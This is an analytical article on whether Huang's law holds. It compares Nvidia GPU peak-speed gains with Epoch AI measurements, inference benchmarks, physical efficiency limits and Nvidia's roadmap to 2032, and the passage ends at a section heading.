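Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity together account for a factor of 800 in Dally's 2026 list, or 9.6 of the 12.2 doublings. On the most generous assumptions, developers could halve the number of bits twice more, doubling the speed each time, keep one of every four values instead of two, and eliminate the energy lost to overhead. Together these changes would yield a gain of 4 × 2 × 1.11, or about 9 times, which is just over three doublings. If four bits and 2:4 sparsity turn out to be the practical limits, only the factor of 1.11 from eliminating overhead remains.

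| Factor | Past gain (2026 list) | Remaining ceiling | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | About 4 at one bit; about 1 if accuracy requires four bits | Bounded, with uncertain room left |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 1.11 to 1.12 | Used up |
| Structured sparsity | 2, though few users get it | 2 if models can keep one value in four | Bounded with room left |
| Second die | 2 | None known, but silicon and power rise with each die | Repeatable at rising cost |
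| Manufacturing | 3 | None known, but returns are diminishing | Repeatable at rising cost |

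## What independent measurements show

Most of the figures behind Dally's factors come from Nvidia, which also chose the chips and formats to compare. The most complete outside record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose hardware database covers more than 180 AI chips from Nvidia and its rivals. Like Dally, its researchers take peak speeds from manufacturers' specification sheets rather than timing the chips themselves. But they fit trends across many chips and analyze each number format separately. Their results are therefore an independent check on how Nvidia compares its chips, though not on how fast any particular chip runs.

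### Speed per dollar, 2006 to 2021

In 2022, Epoch AI compared Huang's law with the FP32 speeds and prices of 470 GPUs, including gaming cards, that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Epoch AI used the original version of Huang's law, a 25-fold increase in five years, which is a doubling every 1.08 years, and concluded that the law was "strongly overstated".

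Price explains little of the gap between Epoch AI's figure and Huang's. Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years, which is a 4.5-fold increase in five years, compared with Huang's 25-fold. Number formats probably explain little of the gap either, since Huang's scientific programs made little use of the shorter ones. But Huang's figure came from timed runs of eight programs with improving software, while Epoch AI used the rated speeds of hundreds of cards. The study shows that rated FP32 speed grew more slowly than Huang's rate, but those eight programs could still have sped up as much as he said.

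The doubling time also depended on which GPUs the researchers included. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for 26 GPU models that developers had used in machine learning, but every 2.95 years for the models that offered the best value each month. The researchers suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories choosing better cards over time, and they considered about 2.5 years the most reliable figure.

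Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the study, later said that FP32 was the wrong format to study for modern machine learning and that the team had known this at the time. The study had left out tensor cores and the shorter number formats that run on them. Its results had led him to think that computing power might be growing more slowly than people believed. He now thought that effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law, though he still attributed most progress to larger budgets.

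Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still charts FP32 speed, the older measure, with a note that AI training typically uses faster, less precise formats.

### Gains within a format and between formats

In 2023, Epoch AI studied 47 chips used in notable machine-learning experiments since 2010. FP32 speed on these chips doubled every 2.3 years, about the same rate as on GPUs in general. Epoch AI separately estimated the speed gain from changing number format on a single chip. Compared with FP32, tensor cores were on average about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times in FP16 and 13 times in INT8, though the study's summary gives the FP16 gain as roughly 10 times. The researchers called the estimate very speculative, and only eight of the chips had an FP16 tensor figure.

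If speed doubles every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain normally takes about seven years. A chart that switches from FP32 to FP16 partway through therefore rises much faster than the underlying trend.

The gap between the formats has also widened. In Epoch AI's data, FP16 tensor speed is about 8 times FP32 speed on the V100, 15 times on the H100 and 31 times on Blackwell Ultra, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks. FP32 speed has nearly stalled, rising from 67 teraFLOP/s on the H100 to 80 on Blackwell Ultra, so measurements of FP32 alone would suggest that Nvidia's GPUs have barely improved since 2022. Blackwell Ultra has two dies, and each is about 40% slower in FP32 than the H100.

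When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, with just over 100 chips, it estimated that raw operations were growing around 20% a year. Its current figure is 36% a year for 16-bit operations, a doubling every 2.3 years. The trend in 32-bit operations is similar, and tensor cores and shorter number formats provide additional gains.

The 16-bit data mix the speeds of two kinds of core, which could inflate a growth rate. For the H100, the series lists the speed of the ordinary cores, about 130 teraFLOP/s, but for the B200 it lists that of the tensor cores, 2,200 teraFLOP/s. From the P100 to the H100, however, the series uses ordinary cores at both ends, and speed grew by about 33% a year, so 36% is probably not far off for a fixed format.

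### Bit-operations and performance per dollar

Epoch AI's newest estimate of price-performance uses a different unit, the bit-operation. A chip's score is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A chip that can perform 1,000 operations per second in FP16, 2,000 in FP8 or 4,000 in FP4 scores 16,000 in every format, so a speed-up that is only proportional to the reduction in bits does not raise the score.

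Some recent chips do not follow that pattern. The table uses FP16 speeds from Epoch AI, FP4 speeds from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and Nvidia's dense figures for Rubin. The B300 is the version of Blackwell Ultra for smaller servers.

| Chip | FP16 score (trillions of bit-operations per second) | FP4 score | Speed-up from FP16 to FP4 | Part of it that the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
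| B200 | 35,000 | 36,000 | 4.1 times | 1.0 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 54,000 | 5.4 times | 1.4 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 times | 2.2 |

The measure therefore removes most of the gain from shorter formats, but it still includes any gain from giving a short format extra circuitry. Including that gain is reasonable for a developer who can use FP4, but it overstates the progress from the B200 to Rubin for one who needs FP16, because the best score rises by a factor of 3.9 and FP16 speed by a factor of only 1.8.

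Epoch AI measured performance per dollar across 24 chips, weighting each by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. After adjusting for inflation, it found that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which is equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years.

Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Blackwell's share of recorded spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% at the end of 2025. The line rises faster than the data did over the whole period because it is fitted to a flat stretch followed by a steep one. Performance per dollar rose from 0.56 trillion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The interval is probably too narrow as well, because the twelve quarters include only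 one large change of generation.

Prices add another uncertainty. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. This is part of the reason Google's TPU v6e appears 2.5 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300. If spending shifted towards Google's chips, average cost-effectiveness would rise even if no chip improved.

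The same study also makes a longer comparison, between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, released a little more than nine years later. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. (In FP16 alone it is about 120 times as fast, so the 200-fold figure must include credit for FP4.) Over that period, performance doubled every 1.2 years, but performance per dollar doubled only every 1.8 years.

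### The like-for-like rate

Huang's law is about speed and not price, so the most direct test holds the number format and the type of circuit fixed and leaves price out. Nvidia has sold FP16 tensor cores since the V100, which makes them the longest series that fits. In Epoch AI's data, the peak rises from about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100 in June 2017 to 2.5 × 10^15 for Blackwell Ultra in August 2025. The ratio is 20.8 and the interval is 8.2 years, so the doubling time is

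8.2 × ln 2 / ln 20.8 ≈ 1.9 years.

Speed grew by 45% a year. Blackwell Ultra has two dies, however, and dividing its speed by two gives a 10.4-fold increase, which is growth of 33% a year and a doubling time of 2.4 years.

| Step | FP16 tensor gain | Years | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.6 times | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2 times | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| H100 to Blackwell Ultra, per GPU | 2.5 times | 2.9 | 2.2 |
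| H100 to Blackwell Ultra, per die | 1.3 times | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| V100 to Blackwell Ultra, per GPU | 21 times | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| V100 to Blackwell Ultra, per die | 10 times | 8.2 | 2.4 |

In the three years after the H100 (fourth row), the FP16 speed of a single die rose by only about a quarter, and most of the gain per GPU came from adding a second die. Rubin's FP16 peak of 4,000 teraFLOP/s is 33 times that of the V100, released about nine years earlier, which shortens the doubling time to about 1.8 years per GPU and 2.2 per die.

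Doubling every two years would have produced a 17-fold gain between the V100 and Blackwell Ultra, and doubling every year about a 290-fold gain. The actual gain was 21-fold, which narrowly satisfies the two-year version of Huang's law if each product Nvidia sells as a single GPU counts as one. The gain per die falls short of it. By either measure, the one-year version overstates the gain by a factor of at least 14.

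Comparisons that allow a change of circuit or format come closer to it.

| Comparison | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 tensor speed per die | 2017–2025 | 2.4 |
| FP32 speed, 47 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 2.3 |
| FP16 tensor speed per GPU | 2017–2025 | 1.9 |
| FP16 speed per GPU, starting before tensor cores (P100) | 2016–2025 | 1.4 |
| Bit-operations per GPU, P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 1.2 |
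| V100 in FP16 to B300 in dense FP4 | 2017–2025 | 1.2 |

Starting 14 months earlier, with the P100 instead of the V100, shortens the FP16 doubling time from 1.9 years to 1.4 because the period then includes the introduction of tensor cores. Moving the end point from FP16 to FP4 shortens it to 1.2 years. Dally's figure of a doubling every year starts from FP32 and also counts sparsity. For peak speed at a fixed format, the data therefore support the two-year version of the law and rule out the one-year version, which instead describes the headline rate.

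### The case that peak speed understates progress

How fast a GPU runs a model depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same die and peak speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second instead of about 3.3. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, the memory upgrade raised the throughput of a model with 70 billion parameters by up to 1.9 times.

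The faster memory accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, and the extra capacity probably explains the rest. In an 8-bit format the model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes for users' requests on an H100 and 71 on an H200. With more room, the chip can handle more requests for each pass through the weights. The H200 would show no improvement over the H100 on any measure in the tables above.

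*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index scores each chip as a multiple or fraction of a GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. In agentic inference, a model works through a task in many steps, and the text from each step becomes part of the input to the next, so memory matters a great deal.

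Both of Li's figures include the growth in the number of chips. Dividing one by the other removes that growth and shows that inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing rose by a factor of about 1.8. If peak speed per GPU grew by its usual 45% in the same year, the average GPU's inference capacity grew more than 2.5-fold, which would satisfy even the one-year version of Huang's law. This is the best independent evidence for the law, but it covers one year and one kind of work, and the sales data include chips from companies other than Nvidia. Gains from better links and memory could also reach limits, so a single year at this pace is weak evidence of a trend.

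Benchmarks that time real models give even larger ratios. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, describe a benchmark that repeatedly tests inference on hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that in this benchmark Blackwell racks performed up to 100 times better than a strong H100 baseline, although FP16 peak speed had risen only 2.5 times. One reason is that the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack are connected by much faster links than separate servers are. Large models now often consist of many "experts", sub-networks of which each token uses only a few, and when the experts are spread over many GPUs, every token must be sent to the right ones. The ratio is given as a maximum because it depends on the speed of service. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, also gives a maximum for Nvidia's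 comparison of Rubin with the GB300.

Much of the delivered gain also comes from software. In the InferenceX results, a technique called multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens on a GB300 about 21-fold, from about $2.35 to $0.11, when each user received 150 tokens per second. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them all in one pass, so it fetches its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. There was no measurable loss of accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

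doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) offers another example. The company used its own AI system to optimise the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s, and reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a standard open-source program. The B200s then outperformed every comparable GB300 result that anyone had published. A reader who saw only the before-and-after speeds might have credited this gain to a new generation of chip.

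Peak speed therefore understates what users have gained from hardware and software together, but it is harder to tell how far it understates progress in hardware alone. A fair test would run the best available software on both old and new chips, but engineers have little reason to keep tuning programs for chips that few customers still buy.

### The case that it overstates progress

Peak figures overstate the growth in speed only if the share of peak speed that programs achieve falls over time. If every generation of chip ran at 40% of its peak, delivered speed would grow exactly as fast as peak speed, so the usual objection that programs rarely reach the peak does not by itself show that the growth rate is wrong. Slow memory is the most likely reason for the achievable share to fall.

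Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic speed from 2010 to 2023. In Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 chips, memory capacity doubled every 4 years and memory speed every 4.1 years. At the study's rates, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in a decade, but memory speed grows only 5.4-fold. A program limited by memory speed, such as one generating text for a single user, would have gained about a quarter as much as the peak figures suggest.

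Since then the gap has stopped widening, at least when the number format stays the same. From the H100 to the B200, memory speed rose 2.4 times, to 8 terabytes per second, while FP16 tensor speed rose 2.2 times. Switching from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to FP4 on the B200 does not reopen the gap either. Peak arithmetic speed rises about 4.5 times, but each number takes half as many bits, so the chip can fetch 4.8 times as many per second. The B300 raises FP4 speed by another 50%, so for developers who use that format, arithmetic has again outpaced memory.

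*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the combined memory speed of all AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. But the estimate counts only high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, so it omits Groq's chips, which keep their data on the die.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GPU memory has become two to three times faster with each generation, but that latency, the delay before requested data begins to arrive, has not improved. This matters most when a chip serves few users quickly, because it makes many short requests and waits for each. Software can hide some of the delay. TileRT, for example, overlaps calculation, memory access and communication. It reached up to 500 tokens per second for each user on one B200 server, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack running conventional software.

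Delivered speed also has no single value that could replace peak speed. Nexithon Technologies reported two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 from a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons published in November 2026.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Delay before the first token, for the slowest tenth of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | Over 0.2 seconds |
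| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | Over 9.2 seconds |

The same kind of system produces 61 times as many tokens in the second case, but each user receives them at a fifth of the speed. A new chip could improve one of these services far more than the other.

Peak speed also doesn't account for power use. FP32 speed per watt doubled only every three years on the chips in Epoch AI's 2023 study. At that rate, it rises about tenfold in a decade, while speed rises 20-fold. The remaining factor of two comes from chips drawing about twice as much power.

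## Whether the past rate can be expected to continue

Some buyers have planned on GPUs getting steadily better. In 2020 Jordan Fisher, head of the cashierless-checkout company Standard, told Mims that his company "could do nothing and just wait", because Nvidia would lower its prices every year, according to a copy of the column on The Lowdown Blog. The argument for expecting the yearly doubling to go on has three premises:

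1. The AI performance of a single chip has roughly doubled each year since 2012.
2. The doublings came from a succession of different improvements.
3. New improvements of similar size will keep arriving.

If all three are true, performance should keep doubling each year. The first two describe the past, so most of the uncertainty is about whether enough new improvements will arrive.

### The record since 2012

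Nvidia's advertised peak speeds rose 12,500-fold from the K20X to Rubin in just under 14 years, doubling every 12 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues say this kind of estimate is inflated, at nearly double the rate they find, because it mixes number formats. In their data on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years.

Their FP16 figure is shorter than the 1.9 years for FP16 tensor cores alone because it combines tensor cores and ordinary cores in one series. The combined series is reasonable for a history of what buyers got, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it includes the one-time introduction of tensor cores in 2017.

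Hruska's second objection in 2020 was that the record was too short. Even counting from Dally's starting point, the law was only eight years old, whereas Moore's law had held for about 16 years when Mead popularised its name. The Chip Letter replied in 2025 that improvement had by then continued for eleven years, and that Huang deserved some credit. By Hruska's comparison, the record will be long enough in 2028, when it reaches 16 years. More years of data make the past rate more certain, but they are weak evidence about the future if the kinds of improvement that produced that rate have run out.

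### Where the doublings came from

The improvements were less varied than Dally's list of five factors suggests. Nvidia got 5 of the 12.2 doublings up to Blackwell by applying one idea, shorter number formats, three times. The matrix instructions of 2017 completed a series of improvements worth a factor of 12.5. Nvidia has since added two new kinds of improvement, sparsity in 2020 and the second die in 2024, but these were smaller, each worth a factor of 2.

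Rubin's dense FP4 speed is 3.5 times that of the first Blackwell racks, even though its shortest number format is no shorter than Blackwell's. Patel and colleagues expected gains from the 3nm process, from moving the link circuits off the main dies, from higher power and from larger tensor cores. A tensor core of this type is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so a larger grid does more arithmetic with each number it receives. They believe the grid grew from 32 × 32 in Hopper to 64 × 64 in Blackwell, and thought it could reach 128 × 128 in Rubin. Google's chips already use 256 × 256, but such large grids are harder to program. Nvidia also sells chips with a few faulty units switched off, so a manufacturing defect disables more of the chip when each unit is larger.

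Rubin's FP16 speed, however, rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.8. About half of the FP4 gain, counted in doublings, therefore came from favouring short number formats over long ones. Nvidia can keep doing this only while there are still long-format circuits to cut. The rest of the gain is close to one doubling in a two-year generation.

### The supply of new improvements

A yearly doubling would make GPUs 64 times as fast in 2032 as in 2026. Nvidia has introduced a new generation about every two years since 2020, so each of the next three would have to be four times as fast as the one before.

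Hruska's third objection was that the industry could not keep this up. He wrote that manufacturers had been picking "low-hanging fruit" and that the supply of useful shorter number formats was limited. He compared GPUs with smartphones, which around 2010 were often nearly twice as fast as the previous model. A law based on that evidence and named after Steve Jobs, he argued, would not have held up by 2020. Since Hruska wrote, Nvidia has halved the number of bits again, from eight to four. Roddy, the Arm executive whom Mims interviewed, thought the trend could end within a decade.

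Much of the biggest recent gain may have come from a one-time correction of a memory shortage. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote, Huang says that Moore's law would have made Blackwell perhaps 1.5 times as good as Hopper at inference per watt, and that the actual gain was 35-fold. Hopper servers usually linked only eight GPUs closely, which was too few for the reasoning models of 2025. These models keep data in memory about every earlier token of every request, which left room for only a few requests at once. A Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs, which removed most of this shortage. Once a model and its requests fit comfortably in memory, linking still more GPUs helps less.

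Huang's figures for the next generation partly support this reading. He expects Rubin alone to raise output about tenfold in the most valuable tier of service. He reaches 35-fold again only by adding Groq chips, which relieve a different bottleneck, memory speed. Nvidia may keep finding bottlenecks like these, but they are in the system around the GPU, and relieving them does not make a single chip faster.

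### Dally's case for continuation

Dally expected the law to hold for the foreseeable future, according to Merritt's report on his 2020 keynote. He was more guarded in Singapore in 2026, when an audience member doubted that AI would get another 10-million-fold increase in computation in ten years. According to the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* transcript, Dally agreed that "some of the easy things have been mined" and said that the step beyond FP4 would be harder than the step from FP32 to FP16. He still saw "room for a bunch of doublings". He also said he could not discuss some ideas because they would appear in upcoming GPUs, so he may know of gains that outsiders do not.

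Dally answered that Nvidia would get there if it could "keep doubling our performance every GPU generation". At two years per generation, which is the slower version of Huang's law, performance would grow 8-fold by 2032 and 32-fold in ten years. The remark was offhand, and Dally may have had a faster schedule in mind, since Huang promises a new architecture every year. Even doubling every year would give only about a 1,000-fold increase in ten years, and the remaining factor of 10,000 would have to come mostly from using more GPUs.

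Several of the ideas in Dally's lecture would make short formats more accurate without directly adding speed. NVFP4 already uses two of them, better scaling and better clipping. Another is the symbol table, which lets the 16 values of a 4-bit number lie anywhere on the number line, at positions learned in training. Logarithmic numbers and further sparsity could add speed, but the remaining gain from each is limited.

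Better memory and communication circuits may offer more. Dally estimates that reading a word from a small 8-kilobyte memory takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50, including 45 to carry the address there and the data back. Reading it from memory outside the chip takes about ten times as much as that. Engineers can save energy by arranging calculations to reuse nearby data and by designing circuits that use less energy to move each bit. This gain is limited too. In the research accelerator where arithmetic took 47% of the energy, eliminating every other use would have made the chip 2.1 times as efficient.

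A prototype chip also gives some indication of how much more efficient GPUs could become. MAGNet, the design tool that Dally presented in 2020 with simulated results, has since led to a working chip that performs about 100 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt when half the inputs are zero. If Rubin draws the 1,800 watts that Patel and colleagues estimated, its advertised peak is 28 trillion per watt, which makes the prototype 3.6 times as efficient. However, Rubin's power must also run its main memory and its links to other GPUs.

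Designers could gain more by building a chip for one kind of model, but Dally warns against this because researchers keep changing the models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used a different form of attention, and a chip hardwired for the older form would have run it badly. He would like future GPUs to include blocks that a compiler can configure for each program, but says Nvidia has a long way to go. He does not think computing without silicon is competitive yet.

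AI may also speed up chip design. The Chip Letter quotes Nvidia as saying that Hopper contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, and that such circuits can be smaller and faster than those designed with conventional tools. Better design tools could bring improvements sooner, and perhaps find some that people would miss, but they cannot remove limits such as the one on how much can be saved by reducing instruction overhead.

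Further improvements are therefore very likely, but the evidence does not support expecting a fourfold gain in every generation.

### Moore's law as a precedent

Engineers kept Moore's law going through a long series of inventions, while critics repeatedly predicted its end. The Chip Letter takes this as a reason not to dismiss Huang's law. A reader commenting there adds the example of disk drives, whose capacity grew faster than Moore's law for years through changes in recording materials, heads, encoding, track density and the number of platters.

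The comparison with Moore's law is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the inventions behind Moore's law reduced one quantity, the size of the features on a chip. New light sources, materials and transistor shapes each let manufacturers draw the same patterns smaller. In the early 1970s those features were about 10 micrometres wide, tens of thousands of times the width of an atom, so manufacturers could halve them many times. Number formats leave less room, since a designer who starts with 32-bit numbers reaches a single bit after five halvings. Disk drives are a closer parallel because their progress also depended on several separate quantities. That progress slowed sharply in the 2010s.

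Moore's own practice is a better guide than extending the total. In 1975 he split the growth behind his record of yearly doublings into its sources, and slowed his forecast because one of them was nearly used up. Treating Dally's 2026 list in the same way means leaving out number formats, complex instructions and sparsity. The remaining factors, manufacturing and the second die, give a combined gain of 6 times in 12 years, or a doubling every 4.6 years. This is probably too pessimistic, since Dally's figure for manufacturing leaves out the rise in power and the excluded factors may not be completely exhausted.

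The Chip Letter reaches a conclusion close to Moore's. It proposes a "weak form" of Huang's law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law, but at a declining rate that began above one doubling every two years. The evidence supports the decline, but the weak form is hard to test as a forecast because it does not specify how quickly the rate will fall. A rate that keeps falling must eventually reach the Moore's law rate, and for a fixed number format it may already have done so. FP16 tensor speed has doubled every 1.9 years per GPU and every 2.4 years per die, while the number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.5 years from the K20X to the B200.

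### Physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) tried to calculate when transistors would become too small to shrink further. The researchers fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in FP32 speed. They extended both trends until each met a limit. They placed the limit on transistor size mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. To limit the number of cores, they assumed that designers could not go far below the smallest number of transistors per core so far, about 600,000.

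In the model, the typical GPU trajectory reaches the size limit around 2030 and the core limit around 2033, and progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s in FP32. Rubin, at 130 teraFLOP/s, is already in that range.

This does not mean that AI performance is about to level off, because the model excludes tensor cores, and Nvidia has put little effort into raising FP32 speed on ordinary cores since 2022. The model also leaves out chips stacked in layers and uses process node names as a stand-in for transistor size. A "3nm" process has gates about 48 nanometres apart, so the model's dates depend on a scale that no longer matches physical lengths.

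Energy offers a firmer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations a conventional chip could ever perform per joule. In their model, the energy of one operation is

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

where Q is the energy to switch one transistor, N the number of transistors switched (and of wires charged), C the capacitance of a wire per unit of length, L the length of each wire and V the voltage. They assumed 4-bit numbers and between 30 and 3,000 switches per operation. The low figure is roughly a bare multiplier in which a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, and the high one allows for control circuits.

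| Quantity | Chips of 2023 | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 200 picofarads | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| Wire length per transistor | About 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | About 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy, so the FP16 equivalent is 2.9 × 10^14. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

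At 1,800 watts, Rubin performs about 2.2 × 10^12 dense FP16 operations per joule, only 1.6 times as many as the H100 four years earlier. Efficiency could therefore rise by a factor of about 130, or seven doublings, before reaching the central estimate of the physical limit. A 64-fold gain by 2032 at constant power is within that limit but would use six of the seven doublings. Ho and colleagues exclude some approaches that might allow further gains, including optical links, computing inside memory, and reversible circuits, which recover energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat.

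A distant limit also does not mean that engineers will approach it quickly. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite forecast that the distance between gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area.

Chips could also improve without smaller transistors if designers used fewer transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves FP16, that is about ten times as many as the multiplier needs. Much of this overhead is storage and control circuitry that keeps the multipliers supplied with data, but designers may be able to remove some of it.

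### One GPU from 2026 to 2032

The projected speed of a GPU in 2032 depends mostly on which past rate one extends. The projections below start from Rubin's dense FP4 peak of 35 petaFLOP/s. The like-for-like rates come from Epoch AI's FP16 tensor figures.

| Rate extended to 2032 | Growth per year | Growth in six years | Peak in 2032 (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 2.00 times | 64 times | 2,240 |
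| FP8 per GPU, H100 to Rubin | 1.72 times | 26 times | 920 |
| FP16 in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data | 1.62 times | 18 times | 640 |
| Like-for-like, per GPU | 1.45 times | 9 times | 325 |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 times | 8 times | 280 |
| Like-for-like, per die | 1.33 times | 5.5 times | 190 |
| Manufacturing and second die only | 1.16 times | 2.5 times | 86 |

The like-for-like rates, which imply growth of between 5.5 and 9 times, are a more reliable guide than the FP8 row. The FP8 row is the best argument for a faster rate, because it holds the format fixed and covers the most recent chips, but it spans only four years, during which Nvidia both added a second die and shifted circuitry towards short formats. Even the upper like-for-like figure holds only if Nvidia finds another gain as large as the second die.

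A 64-fold gain needs much more. The next table shows the gains still possible from each of Dally's factors, multiplied together, under three sets of assumptions. All three assume that manufacturing improves at the pace implied by his estimate of a threefold gain in 12 years.

| Source of gain, 2026 to 2032 | Every ceiling reached | 2-bit numbers and four dies | 4-bit numbers and two dies |
|---|---|---|---|
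| Number formats | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity beyond two values in four | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Less instruction overhead | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 |
| More dies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturing | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Product | 31 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Factor still missing from 64 | 2 | 8 | 37 |

Measuring manufacturing by transistor density instead, at its pace from 2012 to 2022, would double the first product to about 61. But the forecast for gate spacing makes that pace unlikely unless manufacturers learn to stack logic in layers. To reach 64 times, engineers would have to invent or perfect most of the following:

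1. Arithmetic with one or two bits that is accurate enough for leading models, including in training.
2. A sparsity pattern that keeps one value in four and that developers are willing to use.
3. A package with four full-size dies that factories can make reliably and data centres can cool.
4. A further doubling or more from a source not on Dally's list, such as stacked logic or computing inside memory.
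5. Much faster memory, or programs that need much less of it.

Few programs could use a higher peak speed without faster memory, though faster memory would not itself raise the peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, it would grow about 3.5-fold by 2032. If arithmetic speed grew 64-fold over the same period, a program would have to do about 33,000 operations for each byte it fetched to reach the peak, compared with about 1,800 on Rubin. Shorter numbers would offset part of this increase by fitting more values into each byte.

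### Nvidia's roadmap

Nvidia's published plans extend to Feynman, the generation due in 2028. In March 2025 the roadmap was consistent with a yearly doubling. Patel and colleagues listed Rubin at 50 petaFLOP/s in 2026 and Rubin Ultra at 100 in 2027. The whole increase came from using four dies instead of two. If Nvidia has dropped the four-die version, as Shilov's report suggests, one Rubin Ultra GPU will probably be much closer to Rubin's speed, and performance will not double from 2026 to 2027.

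In his 2026 keynote, Huang described Rubin Ultra mainly as part of a larger system, the 144-GPU Kyber rack. For Feynman, he listed a new GPU, a new chip from the Groq team, a new CPU and optical links between GPUs, but gave no speed for any of them.

By Nvidia's advertised measure, Feynman would reach 200 petaFLOP/s if performance doubled every year after Rubin, and 100 if it doubled every two years. A figure near 200 with two dies would be strong evidence that Nvidia had found a new source of gains, unless the increase came from an even shorter number format or a more generous way of counting sparsity.

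### Hruska's test for 2030

Hruska ended his rebuttal by proposing to wait ten years. He wrote that if Huang's law was real in 2020, "it'll still be a real thing in 2030", and that if it isn't, it never existed. This test is too strict, because a trend can be real and then end, as Dennard scaling did. But 2030 is a useful date for checking the claim, and more than half of the decade has passed.

Hruska did not choose a measure. The table starts from the A100, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU when he wrote. Over ten years, performance grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year.

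| Measure | Growth, A100 to Rubin | Further growth needed by 2030 for a two-year doubling | Further growth needed by 2030 for a yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak per GPU | 40 times | None | 26 times |
| FP16 tensor speed per GPU | 13 times | 2.5 times | 80 times |
| FP16 tensor speed per die | 6.4 times | 5 times | 160 times |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, notes that gains in performance per dollar come in spurts as buyers move to each new generation, and speed per GPU rises in steps for the same reason. A chip that arrives in early 2031 instead of late 2030 could therefore change a close result.

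Only the two-year version of Huang's law is likely to come close to holding. This is Mims's definition, which Hruska was attacking, and it says that performance more than doubles every two years. Advertised peak performance has already grown enough to meet that standard for the whole decade, and FP16 speed per GPU needs to grow only 26% a year over the remaining four years to meet it. Three months after Hruska wrote, Nvidia adopted the yearly version, under which performance doubles every year. To meet that version in FP16 speed, Nvidia would need to make its GPUs 80 times as fast in the same four years.

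## What the trend is worth in forecasts of total AI compute

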